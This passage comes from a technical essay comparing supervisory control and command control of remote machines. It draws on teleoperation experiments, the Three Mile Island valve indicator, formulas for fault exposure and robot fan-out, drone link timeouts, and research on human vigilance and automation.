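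These figures assume that the command works the first time. If it succeeds with probability p, a failure takes the full 13 seconds, and the operator can then try again, the average time is 13/p seconds. At a success rate of 50 per cent this is 26 seconds, which is still less than 34. The two methods take equally long at about 38 per cent. But a failure often leaves things worse than before, for instance if the arm knocks over the block, so a command has to be more reliable than this to be worth giving. The calculation also leaves out the time to compose the command, which can be long for a task the machine has never done.

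*Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993), a review of 30 years of research, also covers predictive displays, another way to deal with delay. These displays use a model to show the operator immediately where the arm should be by now, reducing the need to wait for the real picture. Such a display is only as good as its model, and contact with an object is hard to model. The remote computer can help with contact. In one option Sheridan describes, the arm switches to local control when it touches something, so that it yields without waiting for the operator.

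### Routines that saved commands but little time

In 1966, McCandlish tested whether commands bring the advantage that the arithmetic promises. He calls the arrangement supervisory control, in the broad sense.

The task was to pick up a simulated block with a pair of fingers, move it across a computer screen and fit it into a narrow hole. Operators normally set the speed of the fingers with two knobs. They could also press switches to start three automatic routines. One grasped and lifted the block, one lowered it and searched for the hole, and one set it down and released it. The routines used simulated touch sensors in the fingers. The knobs had no effect while a routine ran. The operator regained control when the routine finished, and could also switch it off early.

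Two operators, both engineering students, did the task with no delay and with a delay of 12.8 seconds. These are their averages, mostly over ten successful runs:

| Condition | Operator D.B., seconds | Operator D.B., commands | Operator K.C., seconds | Operator K.C., commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, by hand | 90 | 20.0 | 91 | 22.0 |
| No delay, all three routines | 140 | 18.7 | 129 | 17.1 |
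| 12.8-second delay, by hand | 260 | 32.2 | 230 | 24.2 |
| 12.8-second delay, all three routines | 207 | 20.5 | 286 | 16.4 |

With the delay, the routines cut the number of commands by about a third for both operators but did not clearly save time. K.C. was slower with them. D.B. seems to have saved 53 seconds, but when he later repeated the task by hand he took only 210 seconds, so most of the saving probably came from practice. The number of failed runs did not differ significantly.

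One reason is that the routines were slow. Even without delay, they added 38 to 49 seconds to the task, partly because they stopped all motion before each step. This probably offset much of the waiting time they saved. The operators also had to move the block by hand between routines, which took several movements with a wait after each. Both operators at first thought the job now consisted of pressing switches, although they still had to judge distances and times.

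McCandlish told the operators to use as few commands as possible and not to try to finish quickly, so his experiment is better evidence about the number of commands than about completion time.

The operators were sure that the routines helped when there was a delay. They found the task much easier and seemed less strained, and D.B. objected when he had to do without the routines again. When there was no delay, both considered them useless. In the version of his study that the US Air Force published in 1967, McCandlish concludes that the routines eased the burden of perception more than they shortened the task. He adds that working with routines took more training than working by hand, and that operators tended to want a picture while a routine was running, to be confident that it was doing what they had intended.

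### The SUPERMAN tests

More than a decade later, researchers at the MIT laboratory where McCandlish had worked gave a real arm more complete tasks. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan describe SUPERMAN, a system in which a computer controlled an arm with force sensing. An operator could teach it a task once, then have it repeat the task elsewhere by moving the arm's hand to the new starting point and pressing a button.

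The six tasks were fetching a tool from a rack, returning it, taking off a nut, sorting 13 scattered objects into two buckets by size, opening or closing a valve, and digging soil out of a box. The operator had more to do in some tasks than in others. To fetch or return the tool, the operator only had to press a single button. To remove the nut, the operator moved the hand to the nut and lined it up. The computer then turned the nut, pulled to test whether it was off, and repeated this until it was. In the digging task, the operator decided where to dig and positioned the shovel, and the computer scooped up the soil and emptied the shovel.

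Brooks and Sheridan compared these commands with four kinds of manual control. In the crudest, switches moved the arm at fixed speeds. A joystick allowed variable speeds. In the other two, the remote arm copied the movements of a master arm held by the operator, but only one of them let the operator feel the forces on the remote arm. The participants, one of whom was Brooks himself, watched on television and did each task five times in each condition, for a total of 680 runs.

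Commands were faster than switches, the joystick and the master arm without force feedback. The master arm with force feedback was slightly faster than commands, but commands had a lower error rate than manual control in all cases. Commands saved the most time in the two tool tasks, where the operator only had to press a button, and they helped untrained participants more than trained ones.

This happened without any delay, so commands can be worth giving even to a machine in the next room. Brooks and Sheridan expected a larger advantage with a delay, but had not yet tested it. They also noticed that participants complained of fatigue and boredom during manual control and needed rests, but completed the runs with commands back to back without complaint. The experiment was not designed to measure this difference.

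Commands introduced one new kind of error. In the sorting task, participants occasionally pressed the wrong button, and the arm carried the object to the wrong bucket. An operator moving the arm by hand would have had time to notice the mistake during the move.

SUPERMAN saved time even without a delay, while McCandlish's routines saved none even with one. This is probably because a SUPERMAN command covered more of the task. It could fetch a tool from start to finish, whereas McCandlish's operators had to join the pieces together themselves. The manual controls used for comparison also differed, since McCandlish had no master arm.

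*Man-Machine Communication in Remote Manipulation* (Chu, Crooks and Freedy, 1980) helps to narrow down when commands are useful. It reports on a four-year programme for the US Navy that developed a command language for underwater manipulator arms, which let operators define their own commands and chain them together. Sending the arm automatically to a specified location brought no immediate improvement. Commands that operators had defined in advance significantly reduced the time for a repetitive task, and the benefit increased with practice. High-level commands helped when the task consisted of separate steps with simple paths, or when visibility was poor. They are less suited to a complicated path in clear view, which an operator can see how to follow but would find tedious to describe.

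When commands are chained, the operator no longer waits for a report after each step. This saves time, but if the arm fails to pick up the tool and goes on to the next command, it will try to turn a nut without the tool. Each command in a chain therefore needs a condition that must be met before the next one starts. Chu and colleagues also found that a suitable display of the command queue helped operators remember what they had ordered and follow the arm's progress.

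### When no report comes back

If an operator tells a robot to move 10 centimetres forward and receives no report, the operator cannot tell whether the robot has moved. The command may have been lost before it reached the robot, the robot may still be carrying it out, or the robot may have moved and sent a report that was lost.

If a robot carries out the order "move forward 10 centimetres" but its report is lost, an operator who repeats the order will move it 20 centimetres in total. "Go to position 10" is safer because a robot already at position 10 stays there, however often the order arrives. Computer scientists call such a command idempotent, meaning that carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. "Open the breaker" is also idempotent, but a button that reverses the breaker's state is not, because a second press undoes the first.

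Some orders, such as "fire the thruster for two seconds" or "give the patient one dose", cannot be rephrased as a final state to reach. The sender can instead give each order a unique number, and the machine keeps a list of the numbers it has already dealt with. If order 417 arrives a second time, the machine repeats its earlier report without acting again. The radio protocol for spacecraft commands similarly numbers its messages, and the receiver discards any it has already accepted. Numbering protects against repeats by the equipment, but if a person types the order again, it gets a new number and the machine cannot detect the repeat.

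The operator can also ask for the machine's present state before repeating a command. This adds one more round trip, which takes little time for a circuit breaker but much longer for a spacecraft.

Repeating even an idempotent order can do harm if circumstances have changed. Suppose the operator orders a breaker to close, and the report gets lost. The breaker closed, but the line had a short circuit, so the protective equipment immediately reopened the breaker. The operator sees an open breaker, concludes that the order never arrived, and sends it again, which connects the short circuit a second time. To avoid this, the operator needs a record of what happened after the first order, as well as the breaker's current position.

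### The lamp at Three Mile Island

The worst known case of a report that showed the order instead of the effect occurred at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Early that morning, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened automatically. About ten seconds later, the pressure had dropped enough for the valve to close. The control system cut power to the solenoid, the electromagnet that held the valve open, and a lamp in the control room went out even though the valve had stuck open.

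The designers had connected the lamp to the solenoid's power supply, so a dark lamp meant that the system had ordered the valve to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. In the terms of the table above, they read "started" as "effect confirmed".

Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours, until someone closed a second valve in the same pipe. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it melted. The lamp was only one cause. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling because an instrument showed a high water level, although the reactor was losing water.

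A sensor in the pipe beyond the valve provided an independent measurement. It showed a high temperature, as it would if hot water and steam were flowing through. But the valve had been leaking before the accident and the readings had been abnormal for weeks, so the operators were used to them and did not conclude that the valve was open. A second measurement only helps if it looks different when the report is wrong.

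After the Three Mile Island accident, American regulators required plants to install a direct indication of either the valve's position or the flow in the pipe beyond it. A lamp showing either of these would have stayed lit during the accident. Indicators that show only the command sent to the valve are common because they are cheap. Their signal is already in the control cabinet, whereas a position sensor needs its own cable and has to work inside a hot pipe. On most days the two kinds of indicator agree, so operators cannot tell from the lamp which kind they have.

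### Two people giving orders

A machine can receive orders from more than one place. The control room may operate the breaker while a technician stands next to it with a key to the local panel. If the technician has just opened the breaker for one more test, and the control room closes it because of a report that the work is finished, someone could be killed even though both acted sensibly.

When two people send orders to the same machine, the usual remedy is to let only one of them command it at a time. Numbering the orders does not help, because both are genuine. A switch on a circuit breaker, for example, selects local or remote control, and in the local position orders from the control room have no effect. Repair crews add a padlock so that nobody can change the switch until the person with the key removes it. Selecting a breaker before operating it can serve the same purpose for a shorter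 period, if the selection reserves the breaker for one operator until that operator acts or a timer runs out.

The other controller may be a program. Spacecraft carry lists of commands to execute at set times, and a controller who sends a new order has to know what is still on the list. If the list will turn the antenna at noon, an order at 11.55 to turn it elsewhere will hold for only five minutes. In McCandlish's simulation, the human and the automatic routines controlled the same fingers, so he set a fixed rule that a running routine had priority over the knobs and the off switch had priority over the routine. Such a rule only works if the operator remembers it. Otherwise, an operator who turns a knob during a routine and sees no response could easily think the delay is the cause.

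### An order that no longer fits

A person bases a command on what they know when they give it, but the situation may have changed by the time the machine carries it out. An arm told to pick up a rock at a certain position will close on nothing if the rock has rolled away. Such failures become more frequent as the delay gets longer and the task gets larger.

Military organisations have long faced the same problem between people. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) compares military command with air traffic control and nuclear plant control rooms. It calls all three "distributed supervisory control systems", again using "supervisory control" in the broad sense. A distant supervisor gives plans and procedures to several people on the spot. The plans often do not fit all the local conditions, so the people on the spot adapt them according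 to what they believe the supervisor intended.

Shattuck and Woods studied how senior commanders convey their intent to subordinate commanders who are separated from them in time and space. The aim is for subordinates to adapt an incomplete plan and still act in coordination. For example, a subordinate who is told only to hold a bridge until noon may leave then, as ordered, even if the supply convoy that needs the bridge is late. If he also knows that the purpose is to let the convoy cross, he can work out that he should stay.

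A breaker cannot act on a statement of purpose, but an operator can attach conditions to an order. "Open breaker 12 if the parallel line has room for the extra current, and otherwise report" covers one way the situation might have changed. SUPERMAN's routine for the nut also used a condition, testing after each turn whether the nut had come off instead of relying on a fixed number of turns. McCandlish mentions an earlier computer-controlled hand, built by Ernst at MIT in 1961, that put blocks in a box and searched for the box if someone had moved it.

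Conditions cover only the changes that someone thought of. A machine that can act on a purpose could cover more of them, but its operator can no longer tell from the order what it will do, and it may misunderstand the purpose as a subordinate might. A more cautious machine would stop and ask for new instructions whenever the situation did not match the order, as McCandlish wanted his ideal remote machine to do. Each question takes a full round trip. With a delay of 3 seconds, a machine can ask about every doubtful rock without losing much time. With a delay of 20 minutes, a machine that asks eight times is as slow as an operator who moves and waits.

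## What the machine does while the human is silent

One could object that supervisory control and command control may be the same thing, because every change of set point is a command and machines carry out commands by holding set points. For example, an operator who raises a set point from 60 to 70 degrees has given the controller an order, and a robot arm that fetches a tool on command does so by holding a series of set points for its joints.

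Engineers do not always distinguish the two forms. *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, a documentation page for the drone autopilot software PX4, lists take-off, landing and loitering as types of "setpoint" for fixed-wing aircraft, although a take-off clearly has an end. *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control* (Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues, 2013) describes commanders who set objectives for teams of unmanned vehicles and monitor their progress, and calls this "virtually synonymous with command and control". Here, "command" is military command, which includes both giving orders and adjusting an operation that is under way, so the remark shows only that one job can mix the two forms.

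However a message is worded, supervisory control and command control still differ in whether the task has an end and whether the machine continues or stops when the human says nothing more. "Heat the oil to 60 degrees, hold it there for an hour and switch off" contains a set point, but it is a command because the heater stops after an hour. "Patrol the fence until further notice" sounds like a command, but it starts a process that continues until someone intervenes. The objection therefore works against distinguishing the two by kind of message, but not by kind of behaviour.

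The two differences do not always go together. Mowing with a hand-held mower has no fixed end, but the mower stops as soon as the user lets go of the safety bar. A program might instead run jobs that each have an end, but start the next one unless someone objects within 30 seconds, so the work continues while the user is silent. Neither "supervisory control" nor "command control" describes these machines well. It is more informative to say whether the task has a fixed end and whether the machine keeps working through silence.

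Long commands are a bigger problem for the reply. While a command is running, the machine carries on whether or not the operator says anything, as it would under supervisory control. If an order takes a month to carry out, command control is hard to tell apart from supervisory control for most of that month. The difference between the two is therefore one of degree, and it shrinks as commands get longer.

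### How the forms nest in a drone

A drone running PX4 uses command control and set points at the same time. Suppose a person commands it to fly to a bridge, and a program on a small onboard computer works out a series of positions along the route. PX4 takes each position as a set point and calculates from it a set point for velocity, then acceleration, tilt, rate of rotation, and so on down to the motors. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* describes this as a standard cascade.

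An outside program can also send its set points further down the cascade. If it sends tilts instead of positions, it has to handle position control itself. If it sends values straight to the motors, it bypasses all of PX4's control loops.

When the drone reaches the bridge, the command ends, but the control loops keep running because a drone with several rotors would fall if its motors stopped. It waits by hovering in position. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover, so its loiter set point makes it fly in a circle. In command control, a waiting machine starts no new task, but it may still have to work hard to stay where it is.

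Command control can also operate inside supervisory control. A warehouse program might keep 200 boxes on a shelf by sending a robot for more whenever the number drops. The robot works by command control, but the manager who occasionally changes the 200 to 250 directs the whole system by supervisory control. The top layer determines whether work stops when the manager is silent, and because that layer is supervisory here, the work continues.

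*An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control* (Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues) describes a robot arm with three layers of software. A planner chooses the tasks, a sequencer works through the steps, and small control programs move the arm. The arm maintains an experiment containing crystals, and a human expert has to judge whether each finished crystal should go back. The robot works by itself until it reaches a step where the designers wanted a human decision, then informs the human and waits.

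### How much harm a fault can do

Exposure is the harm that can build up between the start of a fault and the moment a human intervention takes effect. Suppose a fault does 2 units of damage a minute and a supervisor checks the process every 30 minutes. The supervisor finds the fault after 15 minutes on average, when it has done 30 units of damage, and after 30 minutes at worst, when it has done 60. If the supervisor then takes 3 minutes to react and the process takes 2 minutes to settle, the damage grows by another 10 units, to 40 on average and 70 at worst.

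Now suppose the machine carries out commands that each last 5 minutes, and each report reveals any fault. The damage cannot exceed 10 units, and it averages 5 because the fault begins, on average, halfway through a command. The operator's reaction time adds no damage because the machine has already stopped.

If h is the damage per minute, T the time between checks, a the reaction time, s the settling time and L the length of a command, the worst cases are

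supervisory control: h(T + a + s)

command control: hL

The table applies these formulas to longer and shorter intervals.

| Arrangement | Average damage | Worst damage |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory control, check every 30 minutes | 40 | 70 |
| Supervisory control, check every 5 minutes | 15 | 20 |
| Command control, 5-minute commands | 5 | 10 |
| Command control, 30-minute commands | 30 | 60 |
| Command control, 2-hour commands | 120 | 240 |

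Most of the gap between 70 and 10 comes from how often the human checks. Checking every 5 minutes would reduce the supervisor's worst case from 70 to 20. Stopping after each command prevents only the last 10 units of damage, which occur while the supervisor reacts and the process settles. With 2-hour commands, command control is much worse than supervisory control with a check every half hour, which matters for AI agents as their tasks grow longer.

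The calculation assumes that the fault does damage at a constant rate and is equally likely to begin at any moment. It also assumes that every check reveals the fault, which overstates the supervisor's ability to detect faults, because a good controller can mask them. Finally, it assumes that the damage stops when the machine does, but a drum of solvent knocked over by a robot keeps leaking after the robot stops.

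The 10-unit limit also depends on the reports. If each report has a probability q of revealing the fault, the average damage is

hL(1/q − 1/2)

because 1/q commands run, on average, before a report reveals the fault, and the fault is present for only half of the first one. With perfect reports this gives 5 units. If half the reports reveal the fault, it gives 15, and if one in ten does, it gives 95, which is more than double the average for the supervisor who checks every 30 minutes.

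Even this formula is optimistic, because it assumes each report is a fresh chance to find the fault. A report that measures the wrong thing, like the lamp at Three Mile Island, will miss the same fault every time, so there is no limit on the damage. A report is more likely to reveal a fault if it shows both what should have happened and what did. The checklist display that Kortenkamp and colleagues built does this by listing the predicted and actual values of whatever each step was meant to change.

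### How many machines one person can direct

Short commands limit the damage but take up more of the operator's time. If the operator needs a minute to read a report and give the next order, a machine on 5-minute commands takes 10 minutes of attention an hour and stands idle during those minutes. A machine that needs a one-minute check every half hour takes about 2 minutes an hour and keeps working during the checks.

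Researchers who study robots describe this cost with two quantities. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define neglect time as the expected time a robot can be ignored before its performance drops below a threshold. Interaction time is the expected time a person then needs to bring the robot back to peak performance. Together they give an estimate of fan-out, the number of similar, independent robots that one person can manage:

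fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other robots a person can attend to while the first one runs alone. Adding 1 for the first robot gives the total. With an interaction time of one minute, a person can handle 6 robots if the neglect time is 5 minutes and 31 if it is 30 minutes.

A machine with a long neglect time can still be unsafe to leave. Neglect time is an average measure of how well the robot works, and a fault can begin a minute after the person turns away. In the example above, the person with 31 machines might not return to a faulty one for 30 minutes, during which it could do 60 units of damage. The person with 6 machines on 5-minute commands risks 10 units from each. Longer neglect times therefore increase both fan-out and exposure, and an organisation that chooses the larger team risks more damage from each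 fault unless alarms or automatic stops compensate.

Neglect time also depends on the performance threshold someone sets. A person who insists on near-perfect work must return sooner and can therefore manage fewer robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The formula then gives a higher number of robots per person, although each robot gets less done. They also warn that a robot can run alone for a long time and still save no attention if its instructions take too long to write.

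Under command control, performance during neglect typically drops all at once. Olsen and Goodrich, for example, describe a simple robot that drives in a given direction until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Under supervisory control, performance more often declines gradually as the set point becomes out of date, so it is less obvious when the machine needs attention.

Neglect affects a robot much as a slow radio link does. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, observe that an operator who turns from one robot to another introduces a delay into the control of the first, "albeit a voluntary one". Engineers developed local control loops to handle the delay between Earth and the Moon, and the same loops therefore help an operator who is busy with another robot in the same building.

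### Why the estimate is too optimistic

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the estimate with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. Simple robots stopped at every obstacle, a second type bounced off, and a third planned a path around obstacles within its sensor range. Eight people at a time competed for prizes, each with 18 robots, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving.

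| Type of robot | Fan-out, many obstacles | Fan-out, fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bouncing | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Planning | 5.1 | 9.1 |

More capable robots and easier mazes raised fan-out, as the formula predicts. But when Olsen and Wood measured neglect time beforehand by leaving robots alone and timing how long they made progress, the figures were consistently too high. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave robots short, safe goals because they did not trust them with longer ones.

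Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with activity time, the time from one command until the robot stopped making progress or received another command. Dividing activity time by fan-out gave roughly the same interaction effort for all three types of robot in the first two races, as it should have, because the controls were identical. In a later test with one type slowed down, people kept more of those robots moving, and the effort per robot rose slightly. They suggest that a person with more robots spends longer choosing which one to help and remembering what it was doing. If so, interaction time grows with team size, and the simple formula, which treats it as fixed, overestimates fan-out most for large teams.

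The formula also leaves out waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a machine waits in a queue and the time it needs help without anyone noticing:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the machines in the earlier example wait a minute and a half on average, the estimates drop from 6 to 3 and from 31 to 13.

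Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each direct four simulated military drones with one of four kinds of computer support. Interactions averaged 82 seconds, waits in the queue 35 seconds, and waits that the operator didn't notice 264 seconds. The simulation ran faster than real time, so the proportions matter more than the seconds. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones one person could control by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the support. The reduction was smallest when the computer armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

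One kind of support, which highlighted busy periods in the schedule and suggested changes, made matters worse because people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each kind of support, so the exact percentages are not reliable. The experiment also did not vary the number of drones, so it shows how far the prediction falls when it includes waits, not how many drones a person can direct.

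Queues form even when nobody makes a mistake. The simple estimate of six machines per operator assumes that the machines need help in perfect rotation, each finishing just as the operator becomes free. If all six finish at once, the last one waits 5 minutes. If commands average 5 minutes and interactions average 1 minute, but both vary at random, a standard queueing model (with exponentially distributed times) gives an average wait of about 1.4 minutes. About four machines are working on average, compared with five in perfect rotation, even though the operator is idle for a fifth of the time.

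The effect of waiting in a queue depends on the form of control. A machine that has finished its command and stopped safely loses working time, but its exposure does not grow. If the machine instead needs a new set point, it continues with the old one while it waits. If this does 2 units of damage a minute, 5 minutes in the queue adds another 10 units.

*Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes a possible remedy for long queues. A robot in difficulty can either join the queue for the operator or try to manage alone. Trying alone keeps the queue short but risks a failure that the operator could have prevented.

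More recent work suggests that queues still limit robot teams. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates robots that deliver items in a hospital and sometimes need help from staff. Every robot fleet produced more late deliveries than staff working without robots. With two robots, the share of late deliveries rose by only 0.37 percentage points overall and 0.82 points for urgent requests. The increase came from robots queuing for human support, not from robots running out of power. Demand for that support more than tripled between one robot and four.

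*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) argues that neglect time confuses how long a robot can manage alone with how long the human thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the human's misjudgement reduces what the team achieves. In the study, the two most common models both overestimated fan-out, as the researchers had predicted. This fits Olsen and Wood's observation that people rescued robots that did not yet need help. Showing the operator how long each robot can manage alone might remedy this, since making the robot more capable will not help if the operator returns to it just as often.

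The formula can underestimate fan-out when one order goes to several machines. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, notes that older models assume a person deals with one machine at a time. An operator can send twenty drones to search a field with a single order, but may get twenty requests for help afterwards.

### When stopping is safe

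The low exposure of command control depends on the machine having a safe state, a condition it can stay in unattended without doing harm. For many machines, the safe state is off. A parked delivery robot delays its delivery but does no harm, and the oil tank can cool for hours without damage unless the oil thickens in the pipes.

An aircraft in flight cannot wait indefinitely for a human to respond. It can circle, but this uses fuel, and a hovering drone may have only a few minutes of battery left. Both need a further default action for when the waiting time runs out, and they must start it early enough to reach a place where they can land.

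If a nuclear reactor's operators are silent, the chain reaction should stop and the cooling should continue. Control rods can end the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel still gives off about 6 per cent of its full heat output just after shutdown and roughly half a per cent a day later, which is some 15 megawatts in a large reactor. At Three Mile Island, this remaining heat melted the core after the reactor had shut down. No single default is safe for the whole plant, so designers have to choose one for each function.

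Whether a machine can stop safely also depends on where and when it stops. A driverless car can stop safely in a car park but not on a railway crossing. A crane that stops halfway through a lift leaves its load hanging over whoever is below. A good command for the crane therefore ends with the load on the ground, even if this makes the command longer and raises the exposure. Dividing the lift into shorter commands would add reports, but also pauses at moments when waiting is dangerous.

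### When the link fails

A machine that receives no message cannot detect whether the human is satisfied, asleep or cut off. Engineers often solve part of this problem with a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows the link is working. The PX4 drone autopilot requires such a signal twice a second in offboard mode, in which another computer supplies the set points. If the signals stop for longer than a chosen time, the drone leaves this mode and lands or takes another action its owner selected in advance.

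The failures a heartbeat can detect depend on how it is sent. PX4 can receive set points through MAVLink, a message format for drones, or through ROS 2, a software framework for robots. With MAVLink, each set point also serves as the heartbeat, so a drone that is supposed to hover needs a constant stream of messages repeating its present position. With ROS 2, the heartbeat is separate. If the route program freezes while the heartbeat program keeps running, PX4 takes no emergency action and the drone keeps following its last set point. This is fairly harmless if the set point is a position, but if it is a velocity, the drone will keep moving.

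In *Offboard mode*, a thread on PX4's discussion forum, a developer raises a related worry about software that automatically resends the last set point. The developer's team controls its drones by tilt, and a drone that holds a tilt keeps travelling sideways. If the program that supplies the set points has crashed, the team wants the drone to leave offboard mode. The developer distinguishes a crash from a timing problem that loses only one or a few set points. Repeating the last set point is reasonable for a gap that short, but dangerous if it hides a crash.

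A heartbeat signal from a computer does not show that a person is paying attention, because the onboard computer can send it twice a second while the operator is out of the room. To detect a silent human, the machine needs a signal that only the human can give. Many train drivers, for example, have to press a pedal at intervals to keep the brakes from coming on.

The length of the timeout is a trade-off. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 10 metres during a one-second timeout and 100 metres during a ten-second one before it begins its emergency action. But a very short timeout would make the drone land at every brief loss of signal, perhaps in a river. Designers can reduce this problem by making the drone respond in stages. It could continue for a second, hover for a minute, then fly home, landing early if the battery runs low.

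Under command control, a machine that loses its link can often finish the current command, which the operator has already approved, and then wait in a safe state. A set point has no natural end, so the designer has to add one, for example by making it expire unless someone renews it. PX4's timeout does this for set points sent over MAVLink. The oil tank's set point might reasonably expire after a day, with the heater then switching off. But the last set point for a reactor's cooling pumps should never expire.

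The operator needs to know the machine's default behaviour in advance, because they can't ask the machine during the failure. A controller who knows that a drone will climb to 100 metres and fly home after a minute of silence can keep other aircraft out of its way. Cummings and Mitchell note that most robots can follow a preset plan when they don't get the attention they need, but that the mission is likely to suffer.

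When the link returns, orders sent during the failure may arrive all at once, when the reasons for them no longer apply. The machine should discard expired orders, report its present state and wait for the operator to confirm what to do next. It may also need to check its surroundings again. When a human takes over the robot arm that Kortenkamp and colleagues describe and then hands back control, a tool may be at a different angle. Before using an object it has not located for some time, the robot looks for it again with its cameras.

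## How well people watch, approve and intervene

People get bored, tired and used to things, so their chance of noticing a fault depends on the job and on how long they have been doing it. The formulas for exposure assume instead that a supervisor who checks a process will see a fault, and that an operator has a fixed chance of noticing it in each report.

In supervisory control, the supervisor mostly watches a process that runs by itself and has to notice a fault that may occur once a year. In command control, the person in charge mostly judges whether each order is right and whether each report shows that the machine did what they wanted. If someone who directs warehouse robots reads 200 reports in a shift, and one report in a thousand is wrong, they will receive a wrong report every five shifts on average.

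Watching tires people because so little happens, and judging tires them because the right answer is nearly always the same. Both jobs require people to stay alert for something they have learned not to expect.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's advice on alarms and shutdowns follows from a wider argument about the work automation leaves to people. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate every task they can and leave operators the rest, often with little support. The most important remaining tasks are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

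Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level by hand smoothly and with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make it oscillate around the target. A skilled operator who has only watched a screen for ten years may have become inexperienced again. Taking over is also harder because a process that suddenly needs manual control usually has something wrong with it.

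Knowledge of the process also fades, and people acquire it mainly by using it. Bainbridge reports a concern that the supervisors of her day were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, which later generations would not have. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who has to act within a minute can't do this.

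Bainbridge has a more basic objection to monitoring, which she calls an impossible task. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than a person, then asks a person to check that they are correct. The person cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should prevail when the person and the computer disagree.

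Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so her objection is too strong as a general rule. A supervisor who cannot work out the fastest routes for 50 delivery robots can still see that one of the routes goes through a locked door. The objection applies most when checking a decision takes as much knowledge as making it, or when the computer acts faster than anyone can check.

Bainbridge also describes monitoring as very boring but very responsible work that offers no chance to practise the skills it may suddenly require. At one automated plant she knew of, operators on the night shift would go back to running the process by hand unless a manager was there.

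### Losing attention and losing track

Vigilance experiments provide evidence that attention fades. In the best-known one, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and to respond whenever it made a double step. They missed about one double step in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

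Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, says that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She concludes that monitoring for unlikely faults is humanly impossible. Mackworth's results are less bleak, since in the second hour people still noticed about three-quarters of the double steps they were watching for. But his signals came several times in each half-hour, and a supervisor who waits months for a fault probably does worse. Some plants try to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge points out that people can copy numbers without taking them in.

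People who notice a fault may still be slow to deal with it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that reproduces specialist advice, and then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what was going on and what would happen next, took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought people had most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working things out to passively receiving the results. How much control people had kept also mattered. A laboratory session is too short for skills to fade, so in a real workplace this problem would add to the loss of skill that Bainbridge describes.

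Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers of highly automated cars need about 15 seconds to take back control, and that it can be 40 seconds before the car is fully stable. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 450 metres in 15 seconds and 1.2 kilometres in 40. These delays belong in the exposure formula as reaction and settling time, and they can matter more than the interval between checks.

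*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier research, found that drivers who turn to other tasks while using these systems have worse situation awareness than in manual driving. Adaptive cruise control only manages the speed and the distance to the car ahead, so its users still have to watch the road, whereas a highly automated car gives its driver the chance to look elsewhere. Partial automation also requires the driver to watch the road. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on it as mixed. Some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, but this finding is not consistent across the literature.

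### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They distinguished four stages of work: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or extended to a later one.

For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by the results people achieved, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 if it fell with every increase, and 0 if there was no consistent direction.

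| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to help people when it worked and leave them worse off when it failed. Tau measures how consistent a tendency is, not how large, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean that performance dropped by a third. The results for awareness and workload were close to the threshold for statistical significance.

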